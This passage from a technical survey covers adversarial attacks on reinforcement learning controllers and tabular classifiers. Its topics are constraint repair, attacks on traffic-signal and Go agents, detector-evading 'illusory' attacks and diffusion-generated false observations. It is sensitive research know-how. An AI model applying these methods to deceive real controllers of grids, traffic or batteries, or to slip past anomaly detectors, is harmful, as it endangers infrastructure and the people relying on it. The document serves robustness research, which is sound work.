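One option is to differentiate every step of the solver. For the circuit, the derivative of V with respect to P is −0.1 after one Newton step and −0.1117 after two, while the correct value is −0.1118. This method stores every intermediate step, which takes a lot of memory for a large grid.

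The other option differentiates the law at the solution. Differentiating V² − V + 0.1P = 0 with respect to P gives

dV/dP = −0.1/(2V − 1).

This method needs only the final voltage, not the steps that led to it. For several equations, it requires solving one linear system. An error in the voltage carries over into the derivative. Near V = 0.5 the denominator approaches zero, so even a small voltage error can make the gradient very inaccurate.

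#### General constrained optimisation

The attacker can also give the loss and the physical laws to a general solver. Liang and colleagues adapted one, PyGRANSO, to attack image classifiers. PyGRANSO accepts nonlinear equations h(x) = 0 as long as they are differentiable almost everywhere. It reports how far the result violates the constraints and how close the search is to a stationary point, so an evaluator can tell whether an attack failed because the search was unfinished or because the model is robust.

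The remaining error is the tolerance on the constraint violation, which Liang and colleagues set to 0.01 for their images. That would be too loose for the battery controller, where a balance error of 0.01 can account for a whole attack. A final projection or recomputation can remove the violation, but it may also bring the margin back above zero, so the attacker must then check the action again.

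## Repairing observations with whole-number, categorical and logical features

Projection and changes of variables let an attack move through valid observations in small steps. Such steps are possible under range and linear balance constraints, since a valid battery reading has other valid readings arbitrarily close to it. Counts, categories and board positions can only change in discrete steps. For example, the smallest possible change to a queue of 3 cars is one car, which makes it 2 or 4.

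Gradients still exist at these observations, because a neural network can process an input of 3.4 cars just as it can process 3. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and no tiny change to a count is valid. An attacker can use gradients to choose a direction, but must then convert the result to a valid observation.

### Relaxation and rounding

The simplest approach is relaxation, in which the attacker treats each count as a continuous number, runs the attack, and rounds the result. Suppose a signal controller's margin is 0.10, and each extra car lowers it by 0.04 in queue A and by 0.03 in queue B. The smallest continuous perturbation that brings the margin to zero adds 1.6 cars to A and 1.2 to B. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives 2 and 1, which lowers the margin by 0.11 and changes the action. Rounding both down gives 1 and 1, which lowers the margin by only 0.07,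 too little to change the action.

A larger confidence parameter κ helps a Carlini–Wagner attack here, because rounding can easily undo an attack that only brings two actions to a tie. The attacker can also round one feature at a time and rerun the attack on the others. For example, with queue A held at 2 extra cars, the attack needs only 0.67 extra cars in queue B, and rounding that up to 1 completes the attack.

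Rounding changes nothing if the continuous search already ends on whole numbers. In the traffic attack by Saleh and colleagues, the search mostly pushed both queues to their budgets of 4, 10 or 20 invented vehicles.

### Categories and straight-through gradients

A categorical feature usually reaches the policy as a one-hot code. Relaxation lets each entry take any value between 0 and 1, and afterwards the attacker sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. Suppose the code for the true signal phase is (1, 0, 0) and the attack ends at (0.7, 0.4, 0.1). The first entry is still the largest, so the last step restores the true phase and undoes the attack's change. This always happens with an ℓ∞ budget below 0.5, because the true entry stays above 0.5 and the others stay below 0.5.

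A complete switch between two categories has an ℓ2 norm of √2, which would exceed most budgets meant for small changes to continuous readings. An evaluator who wants to allow such switches can limit their number separately.

Gradients can rank the possible switches. If gᵢ is the derivative of the margin with respect to entry i, switching from category i to category j changes the margin by roughly gⱼ − gᵢ. This estimate can be inaccurate because it extends a local slope over a long step, so the attacker should run the policy on the best few candidates. The attacker can test all seven alternatives for one feature with eight categories, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more such features, reaching 512 for three.

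Rounding inside the search causes a different problem, because rounding is flat between its jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and no gradient passes through it. A straight-through gradient avoids this by treating the derivative as 1. The attacker stores a continuous value r for each count but gives the policy the rounded value. If r starts at 3 and each step adds 0.2, the policy receives 3 cars after the first two steps and 4 after the third. The same method works for one-hot codes if the policy receives the selected category and the gradient updates the continuous entries.

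Every evaluation then uses a valid count or category, so the attacker knows immediately whether the action has changed. However, the gradient at 3 cars may not accurately predict the effect of adding a fourth. The search can also alternate between 3 and 4, so the attacker should store the best valid observation found so far.

### Resetting a feature from its formula

When an equation defines one feature in terms of others, the attacker can ignore the equation during the search and recompute that feature afterwards. In the battery example, the attack that ignores the balance N = L − G ends at L = 0.633, G = 0.433 and N = 0.133. Resetting N to L − G = 0.200 makes the observation valid, but it also lowers the margin from 0 to −0.067, so the controller stops charging. The perturbation now has a norm of 0.125.

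The same balance can also be written as L = G + N. Resetting L gives 0.567 and a margin of +0.067, so the controller keeps charging. The attack had raised the load to lower the margin, and this repair moves the load below its true value of 0.6. The attack had also raised net demand, but resetting N raises it further. Equivalent ways of writing a rule can therefore lead to opposite results.

These repairs happen once, after the search finishes. An attacker can instead reset the feature after every small step and continue until the repaired observation changes the action. The table compares the two methods, using steps along the gradient of the battery controller's margin.

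| Feature reset | Margin after one repair at the end | ‖δ‖₂ after that repair | ‖δ‖₂ needed with repair after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | −0.067 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| L | +0.067 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| G | +0.133 | 0.047 | 0.141 |

When the attack repairs the observation after every step, it succeeds whichever feature it resets. Resetting N works best and gives a perturbation only about 1% longer than the shortest valid one. Elimination avoids this extra length, which arises because the attack computes each step as if N could vary independently of the other features.

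### The repair operator of the constrained adaptive attack

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) combines rounding and resetting in an operator for attacks on tabular classifiers. After each gradient step, the attack masks the fixed features, projects the result onto the budget, and then applies this operator.

The operator rounds whole-number features toward their true values. If the true queue is 1 car and the search has raised it to 3.8, the operator returns 3. If the true queue is 4 and the search has lowered it to 2.3, the operator also returns 3. The rounded value always lies between the true value and the perturbed one, so it stays within any range that contains both. Rounding to the nearest whole number lacks this guarantee and could add 3 cars when the budget allows only 2.6.

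The operator resets a feature only if a rule has the form "feature = formula". Simonetto and colleagues restrict it this way so that repairs don't undo each other. Suppose a total T must equal A + B, and A must not exceed B. If the attack lowers A to satisfy the inequality, it breaks the equation, and if it then recomputes A as T − B, it breaks the inequality again. The operator resets only T, to A + B, and leaves the inequality to the penalties in the loss.

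If-then rules are also still handled through penalties. A violation of such a rule can often be repaired in more than one way. In the phishing data that Simonetto and colleagues used in 2024, for example, a web address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. An attacker could repair a violation by adding a slash or removing "http", and the better choice depends on the classifier.

Resetting a feature can also push the example over the budget, because the repair comes after the projection. The attack therefore ends by checking that the example obeys every rule, fools the classifier and stays within the budget. With a budget of 0.1, this check would reject the battery perturbation of norm 0.125.

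#### The battery with coarse sensors

Rounding against the perturbation removes any change smaller than one unit, which can undo an attack that only just succeeded. Suppose the battery's readings come in steps of 0.05. The shortest valid continuous attack ends at L = 0.614, G = 0.443 and N = 0.171. Rounding either to the nearest step or against the perturbation gives (0.60, 0.45, 0.15). This observation satisfies the balance, but its margin is 0.05, so the controller keeps charging.

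The nearest valid observation that changes the action is (0.65, 0.45, 0.20). It has a margin of −0.05 and is 0.122 from the true observation, about a third further than the continuous optimum.

Raising κ doesn't lead to this observation. With κ = 0.1, the search ends at (0.621, 0.414, 0.207). Rounding to the nearest step gives (0.60, 0.40, 0.20), which succeeds at a distance of 0.141. The repair operator instead rounds L and G back towards their true values, recomputes N, and returns to (0.60, 0.45, 0.15).

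The attacker finds the best observation by trying the values just above and just below the continuous result for L and for G, and computing N for each combination. This takes four evaluations, but the number doubles with each additional independent feature.

### What the genetic search adds

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) first runs attacks that need little computation, then runs more computationally intensive ones only on the inputs where the first attacks failed. The 2024 version by Simonetto and colleagues has two stages, the gradient attack CAPGD and then the genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

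The table shows results for six of the 20 combinations of dataset and classifier. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The hospital data concern the survival of intensive care patients.

| Data and classifier | No attack | CAPGD | Genetic algorithm | CAA | Time, genetic | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 74 s | 19 s |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 90 s | 73 s |
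| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 s | 13 s |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 124 s | 83 s |
| Hospital, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 s | 25 s |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 s | 182 s |

CAPGD, the gradient stage of CAA, never succeeds on the botnet data, so there it only added to the running time. On the other data, it saved time by handling the easier examples. In a comparison across all the data that included an older search attack called BF*, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 examples and only the genetic algorithm on 953. BF* did slightly better than CAA on one loan classifier but took more than three times as long.

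More computation helped only in some cases. Extra gradient steps lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and extra generations of the genetic algorithm lowered it in 4 of the 20 cases.

### Repair during the search or only at the end

Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAPGD without the repair step in each iteration. On the loan data, this weakened the attack against all five classifiers. TabNet's accuracy under attack rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, VIME's from 2.6% to 17.9%, and TabTransformer's from 27.1% to 38.3%. This variant presumably still repaired its final result, since a loan application with a fractional count would otherwise have been a failed attack.

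Repair in each iteration made no measurable difference on the other three datasets, probably because the operator resets only features defined by equations. The loan data contain such equations, including the formula for the monthly instalment, but the phishing constraints that Simonetto and colleagues quote are inequalities and if-then rules. On the botnet data, the gradient attack failed with or without repair, so the effect of repair cannot be judged there.

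#### Repair layers in generative models

An attacker can also train a network to produce perturbed examples directly, with the repair built into it. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024) tried this against classifiers in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*. They adapted four generative models to alter real table rows instead of generating synthetic ones. The training loss rewards fooling the classifier and penalises large changes.

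Their repair layer takes a list of linear inequalities and an order in which to repair the features. It changes only rows that violate an inequality, and its output always satisfies all of them. Because the layer is differentiable, the generator can train with it and learn how repair will affect the generated rows. The attacker can also train the generator without the layer and add the layer only when sampling altered rows.

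Adding the layer at sampling raised the success rate in 38 of 48 combinations of generator, classifier and dataset, and training with it did so in 37. The largest gain was 62 percentage points for both versions. However, only one of the four generators, based on a model called WGAN, increased the classifiers' errors substantially. Many of the other gains left the success rate below the classifier's error rate on unaltered data.

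The results of Dyrmishi and colleagues don't show that the layer works better in training than at sampling, although they conclude by asking why it does. Sampling-only repair had the higher success rate in 20 cases, repair in training had it in 15, and the two were equal in 13. The WGAN results varied widely. Against one classifier on a home-equity credit dataset, sampling-only repair succeeded on 93% of the rows and repair in training on 46%. Against another classifier on the same data, the figures were 73% and 95%.

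Training with the layer took up to 4.7 times as long, but the layer added at most 0.12 seconds to sampling. An evaluator could therefore start with sampling-only repair and train with the layer if the results are poor. The genetic algorithm still had the highest success rate in 9 of 12 comparisons with the generators and gradient attacks.

### Discrete states in traffic control

Xu, Li, Wang and Gao (2023) attacked reinforcement learning traffic signal controllers in *Robustness analysis of discrete state-based reinforcement learning models in traffic signal control*. Saleh and colleagues describe the method as a Carlini–Wagner attack on the state. They classify it as white-box, with access to the complete traffic state, and as unrealisable, because it alters the controller's internal state instead of a message that someone could inject. They do not explain how the attack converts continuous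 values back to discrete ones, and that conversion determines whether the altered state could occur.

A simple grid shows why that step matters. Suppose a controller divides the road into cells and receives a 1 for each occupied cell and a 0 for each empty one. Suppose 20 empty cells affect the margin equally, and the action changes once their values add up to slightly more than 1.9. A Carlini–Wagner attack with the ℓ2 norm spreads the change evenly, raising every cell by just under 0.1, for a norm of about 0.43. Rounding then sets all 20 cells back to 0. Changing two cells from 0 to 1 would change the action, but that perturbation has a norm of 1.41, so a search for the smallest ℓ2 norm does not select it.

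The version of the attack that minimises the number of altered features suits such a grid better because it concentrates the change in a few cells. The attacker still has to round those cells and then check the action again.

Another option is to add vehicles instead of altering numbers. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), the signal controllers build their observations by querying vehicles on nearby roads, and a small group of vehicles sends false reports to shorten its own journeys. Each of these vehicles is a reinforcement learning agent that doesn't know the signal controllers' policies. If the controller counts reported vehicles, the counts are whole numbers, and features computed from the same reports agree with one another.

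*Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* uses a similar approach for connected vehicles that share what their sensors detect. A trained attacker inserts one fake vehicle along with the vehicles it reports detecting. This raised the average delay by 62.5% against a controller based on machine learning. The attacker needs no gradients from the controller. Most of the computation is in training, and afterwards the attacker only runs its own policy at each step.

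### Meaningless stones in Go

Board game positions are more tightly constrained than traffic counts, because a position is legal only if legal moves can lead to it. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, attacked reinforcement learning agents that play Go on the standard 19 by 19 board. These agents use a neural network to estimate the probability of winning and suggest moves. They usually combine it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move.

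#### The rules for a perturbation

Lan and colleagues added either one stone or one stone of each colour to a position from a recorded game. They appended the added stones to the game's history as moves, with a pass where necessary to keep the same player to move. This makes the altered position reachable through legal play.

The added stones must also leave the game essentially unchanged. Lan and colleagues used KataGo, a strong Go program, as the examiner, with 800 simulations of tree search per position. An added stone counts as meaningless if it changes the examiner's estimated win probability by at most 0.1 compared with passing. Each stone must lie inside territory that one player already controls, and the altered position must have nearly the same win probability as the original.

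They tested two kinds of attack:

- A value attack succeeds if the victim's estimated win probability was close to the examiner's before the change and differs from it by at least a threshold afterwards.
- A policy attack succeeds if the victim chose a good move before the change and now chooses one that lowers the win probability by at least the threshold.

For a policy attack, the victim's original move must remain good in the altered position, and its new move must be bad in both positions. This second requirement makes the results relevant to attacks on observations. If the extra stones appear only in the agent's observation, the move it chooses is still a mistake on the real board.

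The extra stones could also fool the examiner, so Lan and colleagues made it consider the best move from the original position when it evaluated the altered one. This let them find mistakes even when the victim and the examiner were the same program.

#### The search

After the initial filtering, an average game had about 600,000 candidate positions. Running 800 simulations on each would take too long, so the attack reduces the examiner's work in two ways.

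The search starts from the last position and works backwards. A move that gains something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, so once the examiner has rejected a move for being meaningful, the search skips it in all earlier positions.

The attack also applies a cheap test before it runs the examiner on an altered position s′. Let v be the victim's estimated win probability and V the examiner's. A successful value attack requires |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η, where η is the threshold, while the validity rule requires |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1. Together these imply

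|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ η − 0.1.

The examiner has already computed V(s) for the original position, so this test needs only the victim's estimate for s′. The test rejects more than 99% of the candidates without losing any successful attack. For the policy attack on KataGo's network with a threshold of 0.7, the search evaluated about 232,000 positions with the victim but only 707 with the examiner, and was 232 times faster than brute force.

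#### Success rates

Lan and colleagues first attacked the networks of four Go programs without tree search. The attack tries one stone first, then two if that fails. It succeeds on a game if it finds at least one suitable position in it. The table gives the policy attack's success rates.

| Program | One stone, threshold 0.5 | Up to two stones, threshold 0.5 | Up to two stones, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
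| KataGo | 70% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 87% | 96% | 89% |

Tree search made the attack harder, but only with enough simulations. On 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, policy attacks with up to two stones succeeded in every game when KataGo used 25 simulations or fewer. With 50 simulations, policy attacks succeeded in 68% of the games and value attacks in 58%. In the abstract, 58% is the rate for losing moves, but in the detailed results it is the rate for value attacks. With one stone, the policy attack's success rate fell from 79% at 25 simulations to 21% at 50.

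Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer discussion. They could confirm every losing move by a network without tree search, but only 70% of those by agents that used it. Some of these agents' mistakes were too subtle for amateurs to verify.

Part of the effect comes from the move history rather than the stones themselves. The networks receive recent moves as input, and the attack places the added stones at the end of that history. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's output with its output for a reordered history in which other moves came last. The attack's success rate against KataGo's network fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. This test covered only the same 19 games.

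The attack finds isolated positions where an agent makes a serious mistake, but it doesn't steer a game towards them, which Lan and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Search without gradients and its cost at each step

The Go attack uses no gradients, and gradient-free search also works for other discrete observations. In *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a reinforcement learning agent for demand response, which adjusts electricity use to help balance the grid. They wrote the attack as a nonlinear integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it with particle swarm optimisation. This method moves each of a group of candidate solutions partly towards the best point that candidate has found and partly towards the best point the group has found. The method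 needs only the value of the objective, but it cannot prove that no better solution exists.

An exact solver can provide that proof for small problems. With readings in steps of 0.05, let the attacker change the battery's load by a steps and its generation by b steps, so that net demand changes by a − b steps. The attack becomes

minimise a² + b² + (a − b)² subject to 2a − 3b ≥ 5, with a and b whole numbers.

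The inequality makes the margin negative. Solving the problem gives a = 1 and b = −1, which produce the observation (0.65, 0.45, 0.20). It also proves that no closer valid observation changes the action.

A neural network makes the programme much larger. Many networks use rectified linear units, which compute y = max(0, x). If x always lies between −M and M, a solver can represent such a unit exactly with one variable z that is either 0 or 1:

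y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mz, y ≤ x + M(1 − z).

A policy with two hidden layers of 64 such units needs up to 128 of these variables, plus those for the discrete features. In the worst case, the time to solve the programme grows exponentially with the number of variables. The solver has to start again at every time step because the observation changes.

The genetic algorithm's computation is easier to predict. With the settings that Simonetto and colleagues used, it creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, or 10,000 evaluations per example. That is fewer than a full Carlini–Wagner search needs, but far more than the 10 steps of CAPGD. For a controller that makes one decision an hour, attacking every step of a simulated year would take about 88 million evaluations. Running CAPGD first, as CAA does, would reserve most of those evaluations for the observations on which CAPGD fails.

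Tree search further increases the computation needed, because each evaluation of the victim runs its network many times. The policy attack on KataGo with 50 simulations required about 90,000 evaluations of the victim and 42,000 of the examiner per game. Each victim evaluation used 50 simulations and each examiner evaluation used 800, so looking for one bad move took roughly 38 million simulations.

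## Keeping a sequence of observations consistent

Projection and repair make each altered observation valid by itself, but it can still be impossible given the previous one. For example, an outdoor temperature of 5 °C is ordinary, but not ten minutes after a reading of 25 °C. This problem doesn't arise for classifiers that judge each input separately, but all the experiments described below attacked policies.

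### Rules that link observations

Many physical quantities change slowly. If a reading can change by at most r per step, the altered readings must satisfy

abs(o′ₜ − o′ₜ₋₁) ≤ r.

The earlier value in this rule is the altered one, because the victim policy never received the true one.

The agent's last action also limits what the next observation can be. If a controller has just charged a battery by 10 percentage points, the next observation should show a charge level about 10 points higher. The attacker can't falsify the history of actions, since the controller can keep its own record of them.

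Consecutive observations can overlap. The Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked receive the last four screens, so three of the four were also in the previous observation. An attack that computes a new perturbation for the whole stack at every step can give the policy four different versions of the same screen. Altering each screen only once, before it enters the stack, avoids this inconsistency. But the attacker can then perturb only the newest screen, a quarter of the input, at each step, and that perturbation stays in the input for four steps.

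Forecasts link observations that are further apart in time. If the noon observation contains a forecast of 30 °C for six o'clock, the reading at six should be close to 30 °C. Forecasts are often slightly wrong, so this rule needs a tolerance. An attacker who alters the forecast at noon has to make the reading at six agree with it.

### How a greedy attack runs out of valid observations

Let h be the history of observations the victim has received, altered or not, and the actions it has taken. The feasible set now depends on both h and the true state s, so we write it as F(s, h).

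If a rate limit is the only rule that links observations, the attacker can repeat the same perturbation at every step, because the altered readings then change exactly as fast as the true ones. Other rules can make repeating the same perturbation impossible.

Suppose solar generation can change by at most 0.15 per step and must be zero at night. The true values are 0.20, then 0.10, then 0 at nightfall, and the budget is 0.20. A greedy attacker who wants generation to look high raises the first reading to 0.40. The second can then be no lower than 0.25 and the third no lower than 0.10, but the third must be zero, so no valid observation is left. Stopping the attack after the first step doesn't help, because a fall from 0.40 to the true 0.10 also breaks the rate limit.

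The attacker can avoid this by working backwards from nightfall. The last reading must be 0, so the one before it can be at most 0.15, and the first at most 0.30. This calculation is easy because the attacker knows when the sun sets. When the later constraints depend on chance or on the victim's actions, the attacker has to plan over the possible outcomes.

#### Adding the past to the attacker's state

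*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats the attacker as an agent with its own Markov decision process, in which the actions are the manipulations it can make. The feasible set for observations can depend on what has already happened within the current time step, so the attacker's state includes that information. The best attack then depends only on this larger state. If the victim's policy uses a fixed amount of history, the attacker's state includes the same amount.

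The same construction works when the feasible set depends on history. The equation for the strongest adversary becomes

V(s, h) = min over o′ in F(s, h) of Σₐ π(a | o′) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, h′)],

where h′ is the history h with o′ and a added. If F(s, h) is empty, the attacker sets V(s, h) to a high value, such as the cost of being caught. The minimisation then steers away from histories that lead to a dead end, which a greedy attack cannot do.

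McMahan and colleagues prove that standard planning methods find an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the original problem and the victim's policy. However, the attacker's problem becomes much larger if the attacker has to remember many earlier steps. With 100 possible observations and 20 actions, remembering one earlier step multiplies the number of states by up to 2,000, and remembering two multiplies it by up to 4 million. To stay within a rate limit, the attacker only has to remember the last observation, but it has to remember an altered forecast until the time the forecast refers to.

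### Illusory attacks

Written rules cover only the links that someone has thought of. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, instead require the whole sequence of observations and actions to look statistically normal. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the sequences the victim experiences without an attack, and P_ν the distribution under the attack ν. The attacker minimises the victim's reward subject to

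KL(P₀ ‖ P_ν) ≤ d,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and d is the detectability limit. The divergence bounds how well any statistical test can distinguish the two distributions. If it is zero, no test does better than guessing, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call the attack a perfect illusory attack.

A one-step task illustrates the definition. It starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim should act differently in each. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the victim then observes state 1 twice as often as it should. A perfect illusory attack always misreports state 1 and misreports state 2 half the time. The victim then observes both states with their usual frequencies, but its expected reward falls only to 1/6, so the attacker does less damage by staying undetectable.

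#### A perfect attack with a simulator

In longer tasks, a perfect illusory attack needs a simulator of the environment. Franzmeyer and colleagues used tasks whose starting states are distributed symmetrically around a point. The attack reports the mirror image of the true starting state, which is just as likely as the true one. From then on, it feeds the victim's actions into the simulator and reports the simulated observations, while the same actions also drive the real system.

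This attack needs no gradients or training. Every observation follows from the previous one and the victim's action, so the sequence obeys any rule the simulator obeys. But after the first step, the attack doesn't use the true state, so it cannot pick the observations that would do the most harm.

#### Training with dual ascent

To do more damage, Franzmeyer and colleagues train an attack policy by dual ascent, which alternates between two updates:

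1. Change the attack to lower E[victim's reward] + λ(KL − d).
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(KL − d)), where α is a step size.

The weight λ rises while the attack is too easy to detect and falls when it has room to spare, much like the multiplier in an augmented Lagrangian. (The printed version of the first update has a minus sign before λ, which would reward detectability.)

The divergence between whole sequences is hard to estimate. In their larger experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced it with the average over the last 50 steps of

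‖o′ₜ − p(o′ₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)‖²,

where p is the simulator's prediction from the last altered observation and the last action. This is a penalty on breaking the dynamics. It does not check whether the first observations of many episodes have the right frequencies, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee a low divergence.

#### Victims, detectors and results

Franzmeyer and colleagues attacked policies for four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with at most 17 numbers per observation. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and then fixed the policies' parameters. The detector had learned the normal dynamics and gave each step an anomaly score. A cumulative-sum rule combined these scores over an episode, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of normal episodes.

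The table shows the average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. The ordinary attack uses an adversary trained without a detectability limit. The ordinary attack and the learned illusory attack each had an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 per step.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
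| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

On CartPole, the illusory attacks did almost as much damage as the ordinary attack. On Hopper, the perfect attack lowered the reward by only 29%.

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as normal episodes, as the theory predicts. It flagged about 3% of normal episodes but none of the learned attacks on HalfCheetah, which shows that those attacks' sequences were not quite normal. A test that also looked for unusually low anomaly scores might catch them. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the detectability limit to this detector, so the results show only that the learned attack evaded this one.

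Ten graduate students then watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They rejected 34% of the normal clips, 32% of those with an illusory attack and 81% of those with the ordinary attack. The sample is small, and the CartPole clips lasted only 10 frames.

### Generating observations with a diffusion model

The illusory attacks relied on a simulator and short vectors. Sun and colleagues argue that this approach does not scale to images. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a learned model to generate plausible frames.

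A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from data, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Sun and colleagues train theirs on episodes from the unattacked environment and give it the last four observations and actions, so that it learns which frames can come next. The model replaces the norm ball as the limit on the attack, so the altered frame can be far from the true one as long as the model could plausibly generate it.

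Plausible frames alone would not harm the victim, so SHIFT changes the frame during each denoising step:

1. **Policy guidance.** Like an attack that uses a critic, SHIFT moves the proposed frame x in the direction that lowers Q(sₜ, π(x)), the victim's estimated future reward in the true state sₜ.
2. **Denoising.** The model removes some noise, using a weighted mix of its prediction with the history and its prediction without it.
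3. **Realism.** An autoencoder trained on normal frames copies the frame. The attack changes the frame to reduce the difference between it and its copy, because unusual frames are harder to reproduce.

The diffusion model doesn't depend on the victim, so the attacker can use it against any policy for the same environment. Policy guidance still requires the victim's policy and value estimates, which makes the attack white-box.

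#### True history or altered history

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history. In a driving simulator, it can erase the pedestrians from a crossing while leaving the rest of the scene in place. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the altered history, so it builds an imaginary episode in which the car may already have passed the crossing.

SHIFT-I also withholds the agent's last action from the diffusion model, so the model can generate frames that would have followed a different action. This makes the attack more flexible, but successive frames no longer have to be consistent with the action taken between them. An agent that compared each frame with its last action might notice the mismatch.

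Sun and colleagues tested both versions on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, SHIFT-O cut an undefended agent's reward from 34.1 to 1.2, and SHIFT-I cut it to 12.2. The next table shows rewards for agents with DMBP, a defence that uses its own diffusion model to reconstruct the true observation from the history. "Quarter" means the attack used policy guidance on at most a quarter of the steps, chosen where the victim's action mattered most.

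| Task | No attack | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, quarter | SHIFT-I, every step | SHIFT-I, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | −20.2 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −184.8 | 65.4 | −302.0 | −256.2 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

SHIFT-I did more damage than SHIFT-O in every comparison in this table. In the quarter columns, though, the comparison is uneven because SHIFT-I interferes with more frames. Between guided steps, SHIFT-O gives the agent the true frame, while SHIFT-I keeps generating imaginary ones because a sudden return to true frames would break the sequence. Each figure also averages only 10 runs, and some vary widely, with a standard deviation of 232 for SHIFT-O on Doom when every step is guided.

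SHIFT-O reduced the Freeway reward of DP-DQN, another diffusion-based defence, to 21.8, and SHIFT-I reduced it to 10.6. The norm-bounded attacks, rotations and shifts that Sun and colleagues tried all left the reward at 26.8 or higher.

### Semantic change, alignment and faithfulness

Sun and colleagues describe three properties that an attacker would like to combine:

- **Semantic change:** the altered frame corresponds to a different valid state, not just a noisy version of the true one.
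- **Historical alignment:** that state can follow the observations the agent has already received.
- **Trajectory faithfulness:** recent altered observations stay within a set total distance of the true states.

Under a proposed trilemma, current attacks achieve at most two of three properties: changing the meaning of the image, staying close to the truth, and keeping successive observations consistent. Small norm-bounded attacks stay consistent and close to the truth but leave the meaning unchanged. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the truth, but pedestrians vanish between one frame and the next. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and keeps its observations consistent with one another, but they can end up far from the truth.

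The trilemma is an observation about existing attacks. The paper's only theorem shows how to combine policy guidance with the history-conditioned model and doesn't address the trilemma. Sun and colleagues leave open whether a better attack could improve on all three properties.

Their definitions allow one observation to have all three properties when the environment is random. Suppose zero to two cars join a queue at each step. The last observation showed three cars, the queue now has four, and the attacker reports five. Five is a different valid state, could have followed three, and is only one car from the truth. If the signal changes at five cars, the false report also changes the action.

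In a deterministic environment where the agent sees the full state, the last observation and action determine the next observation, so an attack that starts partway through an episode cannot change any observation without breaking alignment.

The measurements offer limited support for the trilemma. Sun and colleagues compared attacks against DP-DQN on Freeway and found that none was best on every measure. They measured alignment by the Wasserstein distance between consecutive altered frames, which reflects how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. SHIFT-O scored 0.89 and SHIFT-I 0.84 (both in thousandths), with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2, so this measure hardly distinguishes them. It would also give a frozen screen a perfect score of zero, even if the agent had just moved.

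Two detectors based on the same distance missed both versions of SHIFT. They also missed a one-degree rotation and a one-pixel translation, so evading these detectors is weak evidence of alignment.

### Learned realism and written rules

A generative model can learn patterns that nobody has written down as rules. A model trained on a house's electricity readings might learn that load rises in the evening and that solar generation dips when clouds pass, but it would satisfy the balance N = L − G only approximately. Projection makes the balance exact, but it still allows load to jump between 0.1 and 0.9 every few minutes unless someone writes more rules.

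Learned realism is also harder to check. On Freeway, SHIFT's frames had an average autoencoder reconstruction error of about 1.0, compared with 3.5 or more for the norm-bounded attacks. However, SHIFT uses the same autoencoder to improve its frames, so this comparison favours it.

Sun and colleagues also tried a detector for images made by diffusion models. It flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's. They suggest that policy guidance pushes the frames away from those the diffusion model would normally generate. If so, the guidance that helps the frames evade the detector also makes them less realistic, even though the diffusion model was meant to keep them realistic.

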